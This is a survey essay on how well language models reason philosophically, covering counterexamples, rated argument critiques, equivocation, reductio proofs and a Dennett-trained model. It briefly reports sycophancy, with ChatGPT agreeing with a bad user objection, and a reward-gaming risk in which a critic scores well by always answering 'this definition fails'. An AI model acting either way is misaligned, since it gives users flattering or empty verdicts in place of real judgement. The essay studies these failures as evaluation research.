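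They then changed the reward so that the model earned most of the credit for rejecting a program by giving an input that broke it. This raised the model's success at breaking faulty programs from 41% to 63%. Three competitive programmers also checked 400 of its written diagnoses. The accompanying counterexample worked 72% of the time when the diagnosis was correct, but only 10% of the time when it was wrong or vacuous. In this setting, a working counterexample is good evidence that the model has understood the mistake.

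The trial run points to a risk in training models on philosophy. Most proposed definitions of philosophical concepts have counterexamples, so a critic that always answers "this definition fails" will usually be right. Rewarding it only for the verdict would teach it almost nothing about finding counterexamples.

Mathematics also allows this kind of training. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found only one existing set of counterexample problems, and its 1,216 entries were too few to train a model on. They made more by taking proved theorems and deleting a condition. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. If we delete "greater than 2", the claim becomes false, and 2 is the counterexample. The deleted condition also helps narrow the search, since any counterexample to the weakened claim must violate it.

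Li and colleagues generated about 575,000 candidate problems this way. They trained one small model to guess counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that the guesses worked. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 1,058 problems drawn mainly from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best other model they tested solved 127.

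Philosophers could write similar exercises by deleting a condition from a definition, but a program couldn't mark the answers.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Models have also found counterexamples that mathematicians could not find. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a polygon or a cube. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of 3, so it exactly meets this limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%.

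That left a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that the diameter of a polytope with d dimensions and n faces is never more than some fixed polynomial in d and n. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polytope. If the shortest route between two corners can be extremely long, that version of the method can't always be fast.

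In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by an AI model. The model constructed families of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any fixed power of the number of faces. It needed families because the diameter of any single polytope is below some polynomial bound. In *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers guided the work.

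Huiberts, an expert in the field, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that before the disproof, some researchers thought the conjecture was true, others thought it was false, and most wouldn't have bet on either. So the model couldn't have found the answer by repeating what experts believed. Huiberts accepted the result without reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could check it by looking at its corners.

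*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in a single day in October. In December OpenAI followed the Hirsch result with a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, and Lean accepted the central theorem.

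### From polytopes to neighbors

These results rule out one explanation of the Counterexample Game, that language models can't construct a counterexample unless they have read something very similar. The models had to satisfy conditions far more complicated than any in the game.

They don't show that models learned to do this by reading philosophy, or even by predicting text, since training with checkable rewards may have been essential. They also don't show that the same models would beat Opus 4.5 at defining "friend". The models probably would, because a model that can keep track of the conditions in a 57-page proof should also notice when a case fails to meet the conditions in a one-line definition. That would prevent mistakes like the one about the rural family, if the model also understood how people use "close". It would help less with make-believe, where everyone understood the case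 but disagreed about whether to call it a game.

Mathematicians also have a better way to discard failures. A proof checker can reject a failed proof however convincing it sounds, so a model can make many attempts and keep the few that work. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and published results on 372. Drucker and Mahowald, by contrast, counted every attempt. If they had kept only those of Opus's counterexamples that Opus itself accepted, the share acceptable to a human rater would have risen from 32% to 47% on the set that people rated, so most of the remaining counterexamples would still have been bad.

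Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm only that a formal statement has been proved. As Leech and colleagues note, someone also has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. This is manageable for polytopes, because mathematicians agree on what a face, an edge and a diameter are. Someone could also write a formal definition of "neighbor" that treats two miles as close, and Lean could then check which families are neighbors. But Lean couldn't check whether that definition matches the ordinary concept, which is the question the raters were trying to answer.

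## Drawing distinctions and judging objections

A critic might object that a philosophical argument uses a word in two senses, or that it supports only a weaker claim than its conclusion. Most philosophical objections, like these, aren't counterexamples to one-line definitions. To judge such an objection, a reader often has to draw a distinction, for example between the claim under attack and a similar claim that nobody made. No program can check these judgements, but researchers can compare a model's judgements with experts'.

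### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (dated September 2025, posted July 2026), by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues, contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Many of the positions came from books, and others from blogs, magazines and student coursework. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six experts rated the critiques, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on even a short one. Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

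The team couldn't grade models' answers on whether people have free will, because philosophers have no agreed answer and no agreed way of finding one. But they think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the argument responds to a particular text. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Bob objects that the theory fails if the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice hasn't mentioned infinite cases, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite ones.

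To test this idea, four of the experts separately rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were supposed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because the others disagreed. Afterwards, large disagreements remained on only three critiques. The experts came to agree closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

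One remaining disagreement was over a critique of the view that only interference by others can make someone unfree, so lacking money makes people less able to use their freedom but not less free. The critic compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The experts' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 out of 1, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison. The experts were close colleagues, and the team acknowledges that other raters might have disagreed more.

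### What the experts rated

The experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critic claims is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a reader can work out what the critic means, after some effort.
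- Dead weight: how much of the text adds nothing to the argument.

They also scored whether the critique stuck to a single issue and gave it an overall score. The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. The expert then adjusts it for insight, mistakes and padding.

The rating instructions include an example in which someone argues that an AI with perfect memory is potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an AI dangerous, and describes a harmless AI that has it. The reply has high strength because its counterexample refutes the claim it attacks, but very low centrality because nobody claimed that such an AI must be dangerous. If its strength were 0.9 and its centrality 0.1, the product would be only 0.09. A judge who missed the difference between "potentially"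 and "necessarily" would rate the reply much higher.

The instructions also give critics no credit for sounding philosophical. A complaint that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" adds nothing unless the critic names one of them. Appeals to authority don't strengthen a critique either, so a critic of the view that mind and matter are separate gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject it.

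### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. One position in the dataset offers a purported counterexample using characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look factual, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

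One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word appears only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could be wrong. Someone who thinks that Bertie should stay away from Madeline, or that nobody has any moral obligations, can accept the premise without contradiction. Similarly, a historian makes no moral claim by writing that people once believed they ought to burn heretics.

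Another critique begins with almost the same sentence, but the flaw it describes is in the second premise. For the argument to work, the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true has to imply that whenever she thinks we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a moral claim, although the premise doesn't contain the word "ought". The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques differ on the distinction between reporting that someone holds a moral belief and asserting that the belief is true. A judge who looks for the word "ought" will misclassify both premises, because the word appears in the premise that makes no moral claim and not in the one that does.

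Philosophers could still argue about the better critique. If Aunt Dahlia had opinions only about the weather, saying they were all true wouldn't commit anyone to a moral claim. So whether the second premise is a moral claim seems to depend on what she believes. Even with this difficulty, the better critique is a serious objection, while the first one misreads the premise.

Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It called the text a "focused, devastating critique" of an argument that relied on "linguistic sleight-of-hand". It went through every dimension in order and gave a reason for each score, so its answer looked like careful work.

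Opus 4 also came close to the right answer. It wrote that the first premise was "grammatically descriptive" because it describes what someone believes, which is half of the correct distinction. But it also wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the content of the belief, and called this a well-known fallacy. Its answer did not address whether the premise could be true if Bertie had no obligation to marry anyone. Its comments on the other dimensions mostly repeated the mistake, and it praised the critique for identifying the flaw precisely.

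This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, so it doesn't show how the model usually performed. But the team considers it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches a verdict without much thought. They found that techniques such as including a few rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

### How well models rank critiques

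To score a model on the whole dataset, the team compares its overall ratings with Cooper's. Suppose Cooper gave two critiques of the same position the scores r₁ and r₂, and r₁ is higher. The model's loss on this pair is

- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher
- r₁ − r₂ if it rates the second critique higher
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if it rates them equally

The team averages these losses over all pairs for each position, then over positions, and calls the result the weighted pairwise ranking error. Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that ranks the wrong one higher has a loss of 1. If she had given them 0.43 and 0.45, the loss would be only 0.02. This makes sense because such a small difference might be mostly noise.

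| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so a judge who got every pair wrong would have an error of about 0.346. GPT-5's error was about 23% of that maximum, compared with 50% for random ratings. The margins of error are mostly around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. But GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 nano was no better than random.

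Stronger models therefore tended to be better judges of philosophical arguments. The team had thought they might not be, because developers might train newer models more heavily to please users, or make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. If such training did harm the models' judgement, other improvements outweighed the harm.

GPT-5 still matched Cooper's ratings less closely than her colleagues did. For the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld had rated, the team used a different measure that combines several dimensions, and Oesterheld's average loss against her first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208.

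Models have improved since then. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later study by the dataset's team, reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a small evaluation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. A model's score on this version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts don't agree perfectly with one another.

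The best models were still well below 85 in August, but scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the limit in about a year. Claude Opus 5 led their overall index with 73.6, out of an estimated maximum of about 91. The rated arguments make up 60% of that index, and two other tests make up 20% each. Opus 5 must therefore have scored at least 56 on the rated arguments, even if it scored 100 on both other tests.

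One of the other two tests consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can predict your choice. These questions have definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The other test checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The best models scored well below the estimated limit on that test, as they did on the rated arguments.

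### Extended reasoning

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, turning on extended reasoning (often called "thinking") made little difference to models' ranking error. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1, but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.112 to 0.118 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most such changes were small compared with the margins of error.

This somewhat surprised the team, who believe that longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that developers train models to think mainly on mathematics and coding problems, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. If so, rewarding correct mathematics teaches models less about judging objections than we might hope.

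But every model was prompted to think step by step before rating a critique, so even those with the reasoning feature turned off wrote out their reasons. The results therefore show only that more thinking of the kind developers had trained added little to this prompted reasoning, not whether reasoning helps at all.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares models that could reason in writing before giving a number with models that had to give one immediately. Written reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, from 0.108 to 0.100. Some reasoning therefore seems to help, at least for the stronger model, but how much probably depends on how the model uses it. Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs about Aunt Dahlia but used most of them to defend its first impression.

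### Judging by style

Strong and weak critiques in the dataset also differ in style. The team warns that a disproportionate number of the model-written critiques are weak, while the long critiques the team wrote are nearly always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognizing who wrote a critique, without following the argument. Except in some early ratings, the experts weren't shown the source of a critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it, which might have influenced their ratings.

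Even an expert who ignores style has to decide how much understanding to read into a text. The team found that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then continued in a way that showed they hadn't understood it. An expert can easily see an obvious good objection in a vague sentence that only hints at it. The team suggests choosing positions that critics can refute only with a fairly detailed argument, since readers are unlikely to mistake a vague reply for one.

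*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether style misleads models. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' overall ratings as a single digit from 0 to 9. They then looked at critiques from one test set that the main expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Number of critiques | 58 | 42 |
| Average score before training | 0.72 | 0.62 |
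| Scored 0.9 or higher before training | 29% | 10% |
| Scored 0.9 or higher after training | 0% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen greatly overrated bad critiques, much as Opus 4.5 overrated bad counterexamples. It overrated model-written critiques the most, possibly because it mistook fluent, confident prose for good argument. But the team had deliberately included some model-written critiques that earlier model judges had overrated, so these critiques may have been unusually misleading.

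Training might only have taught Qwen to distrust prose that sounds like a model's. To check this, the researchers tested it on reworded versions of the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, and both gave the reworded critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals. Mandarin translations gave less consistent results. The researchers had split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and in two of these the trained model did worse than the untrained one in Mandarin. They think this may be partly because they stopped training too early. They tried longer training on only one split, where the model had already improved in Mandarin. Its ranking error fell further, from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin and from 0.076 to 0.053 in English.

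These results make it unlikely that Qwen had just memorized the wording of good and bad critiques. They don't rule out every kind of superficial judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. A translation can preserve a critique's length, the order of its points and its confident tone.

The longer training used only 262 critiques. A model that couldn't already judge philosophy seems unlikely to learn how from so few examples. The researchers conclude that models have more ability to judge arguments than they normally show. Some of the improvement might also come from learning the main expert's standards and preferences, particularly since the test used the same expert's ratings.

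Other kinds of training may have little effect on this ability. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four Gemma and Qwen models to turn down risky gambles and also tested them on the rated arguments. The training made the models, especially the Gemma ones, much more cautious but hardly changed how well they judged critiques.

### Words that change their meaning

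"Ought" means the same thing throughout the Aunt Dahlia argument, so the argument doesn't depend on an ambiguous word. Equivocation tests a model's ability to draw distinctions in a different way, because the model has to notice that a word has changed its meaning between steps.

Early results on ambiguity were poor. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. They identified ambiguity by its effect on what a sentence implies. For instance, "Anna saw the man with the telescope" implies on only one reading that the man had a telescope. When GPT-4 wrote out the sentences' different meanings, crowd workers judged its answers correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the answers in the dataset.

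GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The approach is still useful because a model has to identify what each reading of a sentence means to pass, not just remark that the sentence is ambiguous.

A model might also be sensitive to an ambiguity without mentioning it. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) describes a way to detect this in questions that a model handles badly. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty, or entropy, H, when it processed the original question x and a clarified version x′. They classified the question as ambiguous for the model if

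H(x) − H(x′) > ε

where ε is a threshold that they chose. In other words, if clarifying the question makes the model much less uncertain, the original wording was probably part of the difficulty.

This method looks at one question at a time, which isn't enough to catch equivocation. For example, someone might argue that death is happiness because both are "the end of life". Readers would accept either premise on its own. They would see the problem only when they combined the premises, because the conclusion follows only if "end" means the same thing in both.

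More recent tests include whole arguments. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) introduced a test of whether models can resist fallacies, including equivocation. Human annotators checked that each equivocal argument used a word with several meanings to connect unrelated things. Their examples were "light", which can refer to weight or vision, and "law", which can be legal or physical. Someone might argue, for example, that parliament can repeal any law, so it can repeal the law of gravity.

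A model could reject that argument because its conclusion is absurd, without identifying how it misuses the word "law". *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a logic test built from formal rules, has a similar weakness. One of its fallacious arguments takes a figurative expression about time literally and concludes that time moves more slowly in poorer countries. Any model with some knowledge of physics can identify that conclusion as false.

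Equivocation in philosophy is usually harder to spot, because the meanings are closely related and the conclusion may be plausible. In the argument about money and freedom, someone could first use "free" to mean that nobody is interfering with a person, and later to mean that the person has real options. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two senses of the word or two theories of the same thing. A test of such cases would need expert raters, who might disagree as much as they did about the person born without legs.

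Breaking the task into steps doesn't remove this difficulty. *Follow My Lead* (2025) gives models a list of yes-or-no questions for each fallacy. In the accent fallacy, for example, a change of emphasis changes the meaning of a statement. "We shouldn't speak ill of our friends" sounds like general advice about kindness, but stressing "friends" suggests that we may speak ill of everyone else. The model has to answer whether there is an original statement, whether something in it is emphasized, whether someone has reinterpreted it with different emphasis, and whether this changes its meaning. The first three questions are mostly about the wording, but the last requires the model to understand both versions.

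A model that objects to everything would also do well on a test that contains only fallacies. Many sound arguments contain words with more than one meaning, so a good test should include some of these arguments. For example, an argument can use "bank" for both a lender and the side of a river without equivocating, as long as no step depends on the two senses being the same.

Under the instructions for the rated arguments, a critique should receive a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. The critic therefore has to notice both readings and answer both. Human experts find this hard too. The team reports that different interpretations of the texts were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that they struggled to resolve.

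## Arguing by reductio

A critic who draws a distinction normally believes every sentence of the objection. A critic who argues by reductio has to write several sentences that may well be false, remember which ones they are, and take them back at the end. The move has five steps:

1. Suppose the claim under attack. (To prove a statement, suppose that it is false.)
2. Work out what follows from the supposition together with premises that both sides accept.
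3. Reach a contradiction, or a result too absurd to believe.
4. Leave the supposition, along with everything that depended on it.
5. Decide what to reject.

A model that had learned only the phrasing could write "suppose, for contradiction" and "which is absurd" in the right places and still get any of these steps wrong.

### A proof and its imitation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a simple formal language. One of their problems, simplified and turned into a story about a party, has three rules:

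- If Ben comes, Ann comes.
- If Cara comes, Ann comes.
- If Ben and Cara both come or both stay home, Cara comes.

We can prove that Ann comes. Suppose, for contradiction, that she stays home. Ann would come if Ben or Cara came, so both of them stay home. But if Ben and Cara both stay home, Cara comes. Cara can't both come and stay home, so Ann comes.

Here is an imitation for comparison: "Suppose, for contradiction, that Ann stays home. Ann comes if Cara does. So Ann comes, which contradicts our supposition. Therefore Ann comes."

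The imitation has the right opening, the right ending and a true conclusion, but nothing in it shows that Cara comes. It would still pass a test that graded only conclusions.

A writer can also make a mistake after the supposition ends, for example by adding that Ben, as we have seen, stays home. The proof showed this only on the supposition that Ann stays home, which turned out to be false. *Generative Logic* (2025), which describes an automatic reasoning program, explains the rule that prevents this mistake. Reasoning inside a supposition may use what the argument has already established outside it. After the supposition ends, we may keep an if-then statement, such as "if Ann stays home, Ben does", but not the statement on its own that Ben stays home.

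GPT-5 failed the original version of the party problem in much the same way as the imitation. In terms of the story, it wrote a comment in its proof saying it would show that Cara's absence leads to a contradiction. It then considered the case in which she stays home and simply asserted that Ann comes. The checking program rejected that step. DeepSeek-V3's plan for another problem had even less content. The plan was to derive a contradiction by "systematically applying inference rules", which, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, amounts to saying that the strategy is proof by contradiction.

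Errors of this type can look correct in form. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), every wrong answer to a proof-by-contradiction task was a well-formed formula that used only terms from the given facts. In a related task, the model sometimes chose the wrong pattern of proof and then made up the premises the pattern needed.

The phrasing of a reductio can also appear in a valid proof that doesn't need it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou show a proof from an automatic theorem prover that starts with the supposition that a statement is false, derives the statement in 15 steps without using that supposition, and ends with the contradiction. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all solved the same problem with a direct proof of eight steps, without the supposition.

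### Learning to suppose

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (Saparov et al., 2023) tested models on artificial problems that gave premises and a conclusion to prove, covering six rules of deduction. Models extended many of the rules to new cases, but they needed explicit demonstrations of proof by contradiction and of proof by cases, in which the writer supposes each alternative in turn and shows that they all lead to the same conclusion. Only these two of the six rules require a supposition, so the models probably found supposing harder than other kinds of inference.

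*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on the same problems, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt. Models began to succeed at proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. However, the model just below this threshold was the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and the one just above it was Stable LM 2, from 2024, which had trained on far more text. The threshold may therefore reflect training data as much as size.

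Hsiao and Dutta also trained six of the smallest models on examples of all six rules. They report significant gains on the four rules that need no supposition. Larger models might have learned more from the examples, as they might have from the syllogisms that Betz and colleagues used. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) found that Llama models could learn to write proofs in Boolean logic from generated examples, and that the larger models did better on deeper proofs.

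These limits no longer hold. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of models' written reasoning, found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 passages in which a model explored alternatives by assuming one at a time. It also points out that graders should treat a false statement differently when it follows from a deliberately false assumption. A grader that marked every false sentence as an error would penalize a good reductio.

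The results from Arkoudas and Batzoglou show how fast models improved. Half of their 400 short problems had no premises and asked for an if-then statement, so a model would normally start by supposing the "if" part. The harder problems disguised puzzles such as coloring a graph as lists of logical formulas. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models got right, ignoring small slips of notation in the proofs they wrote:

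| Model | Writing short proofs | Writing harder proofs | Checking long, nested proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 1 | not tested |
| o3 | 80 | 22 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 37 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 44 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 53 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 72 | 48 |

The last column comes from 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with an average of about 215 suppositions each. A typical supposition was nested about five levels deep. Only nine of the proofs contained an error, so a model could have scored 82% by calling every proof valid. All four models that took this test did worse, including GPT-5.4 with 44%, so they must have rejected many valid proofs. On a different set of proofs, mostly much shorter and with little nesting, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. The nesting, the length, or both may have caused the difference.

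Reductio is unusually vulnerable to careless steps, because the writer is looking for a contradiction and almost any mistake can supply one. Gemini 3.1 once treated "A6" and "not A7" as contradictory, though they are compatible. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one bad step from each logically faulty proof by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every step, gave counterexamples, and rated most of the questions trivial. This supports the view that models have abilities they don't reliably use, although a step is also easier to judge alone than in the middle of a long proof.

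Models can also miss real contradictions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of rules in which some statement implied its own denial and the denial implied the statement. Supposing either one leads to a contradiction, so the rules can't all be true. GPT-OSS detected this 92% of the time with five rules but only 40% of the time with 100. Qwen3-Next fell from 100% to 77%, and two Phi models fell to zero.

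A Llama model with 70 billion parameters never detected more than 20% of the contradictions, apparently because it called nearly everything consistent. It correctly called one group of ten-rule puzzles consistent every time, but when it had to give values that satisfied the rules, it succeeded in 1.7% of cases.

Since then, models have produced much longer computer-checked proofs, including the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof that uses a result outside the supposition it depends on. So a model that can write long proofs in Lean can keep track of suppositions, at least with a checker to catch its mistakes, which it doesn't have when writing a philosophy essay.

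Lean also certifies the formal proof, but an English explanation of it could still contain a bad argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) addresses this problem in Euclid's proofs by translating them into Lean sentence by sentence. In one proof, Euclid supposes that two sides of a triangle are unequal and derives a result he calls absurd.

### Choosing what to give up

Mathematicians rarely have to think about the last step of a reductio, because they have already accepted the axioms and so reject the supposition. Philosophers often have a choice at that step, partly because their arguments tend to end in something implausible rather than a contradiction.

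For example, a critic of utilitarianism describes a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. The critic supposes that the view is true, adds that killing the visitor would produce the most well-being, and concludes that the surgeon ought to do it. These three statements can't all be true:

- The right act is always the one that produces the most well-being.
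- Killing the visitor would produce the most well-being.
- Killing the visitor would be wrong.

The critic wants us to give up the general view. A defender might instead argue that the killing wouldn't produce the most well-being, because it would make people afraid of hospitals. A bolder defender might accept that the surgeon should kill the visitor. All three responses are consistent, so we can't choose between them by logic alone.

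Probabilities make the same point. At most two of the statements can be true, so anyone who assigns them probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ should respect

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 2

If someone finds the statements 80%, 90% and 95% likely, the probabilities add up to 2.65, and they must lower that total by at least 0.65. The inequality doesn't determine which of the three probabilities should fall.

The same choice comes up in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you were going to perform. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Learning that you are going to smoke would be bad news about your genes, so the theory seems to forbid a harmless pleasure. Critics reject the theory for this reason. Some defenders keep the theory and deny that it has this implication. They reply that you would already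 have noticed the craving, so the decision to smoke would give you no further bad news.

A philosopher who discovers that four of her premises are inconsistent has to decide which one to give up. Formal tests usually remove this choice. In one of the graph-coloring problems, Gemini 3.1 worked out what the formulas represented and showed that four of the premises contradicted each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a model that has found one can go on to prove whatever the exercise asks for.

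Some logicians use paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't make every other claim provable. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combined such a logic with a language model to check 940 stated and inferred claims about medicines. The system found 92 contradictions, many of them caused by medically serious errors such as the inference that opioids aren't addictive, and could still reason with the other claims. But finding a contradiction this way doesn't show which of the claims behind it is false.

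A single conversation gives a hint of how a model can behave when someone questions a premise. In *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic*, a draft note, JSO (2026) asked ChatGPT about this argument: either there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; therefore, there is something. Without receiving any new information, ChatGPT called the argument sound, withdrew that verdict because nobody had independently shown that there isn't nothing, and then called it sound again.

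ChatGPT also gave in to a bad objection. It had written "something exists" as ∃x(x = x), which is standard, although the formula adds no assumption if the logic already rules out an empty world. JSO objected that this formula is the law of identity, but that law means that everything is identical to itself, while the formula means only that something is. ChatGPT still began its reply with "Correct". One conversation full of leading questions is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a test of this choice has to separate a model's own judgement from what the user seems to want.

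None of the tests above required a model to choose between accepting an implausible result and rejecting a premise it found plausible. The decision-theory questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index don't require this either, because they have definite answers. To test this, researchers could use sets of three statements like the ones about the surgeon. They would first ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely it thinks each statement is. They would then write three versions of the argument, supposing a different statement "for contradiction" in each and using the other two to refute it.

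Because the three versions would contain the same reasons, a model that weighed the statements would tend to reject the same one each time, usually the one it had found least likely. If the model had learned only the phrasing, it would tend to reject whichever statement it was told to suppose. Graders could score the test without agreeing about whether the surgeon should kill the visitor.

A model could pass a consistency test by always defending common sense, so the researchers should also change the facts. If the hospital couldn't keep the killing secret, for example, the statement that killing the visitor would produce the most well-being would be less plausible, and the model should become more willing to reject it. Later in the same conversation, the researchers could ask about a case that depends on the rejected statement, to see whether the model had really given it up.

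## What whole essays and published papers show

A philosophy paper needs dozens of moves that fit together. Its author has to find a thesis worth defending, choose which objections to answer, and make sure page 20 doesn't rely on a claim she gave up on page 3. A model that can refute a one-line definition might not manage this. Whole essays test more than single moves do, but the results are harder to interpret because readers judge the style and the argument at the same time.

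### A model trained on Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained a model on the writing of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett gave them all his philosophical work in digital form. They continued the training of GPT-3, then the most powerful model OpenAI offered, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens in total.

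GPT-3 was a base model that hadn't been trained on human ratings, and the extra training also only taught it to predict text. The experiment therefore comes closer than most to showing what a model learns from philosophical prose. But it didn't compare the model with GPT-3 before the extra training, so it can't show how much of the result came from Dennett's books and how much the model could already do.

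Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a "self" is and how people come to think of themselves as having one. His written answers ran from 40 to 122 words. They then put the same questions to the model, in the format of an interview with Dennett, and collected four answers to each. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett's view in the third person, and one that might have caused offense, but they never chose answers for their quality. They cut the rest to about the length of Dennett's own and made the punctuation uniform so that details such as quotation marks wouldn't identify the model's answers.

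Each participant saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the model's four and guessed which was his, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants also rated how much each answer sounded like something Dennett might say, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). A group of paid online participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, instead guessed which answer was by "the actual human philosopher" and rated how much each one sounded like a philosopher.

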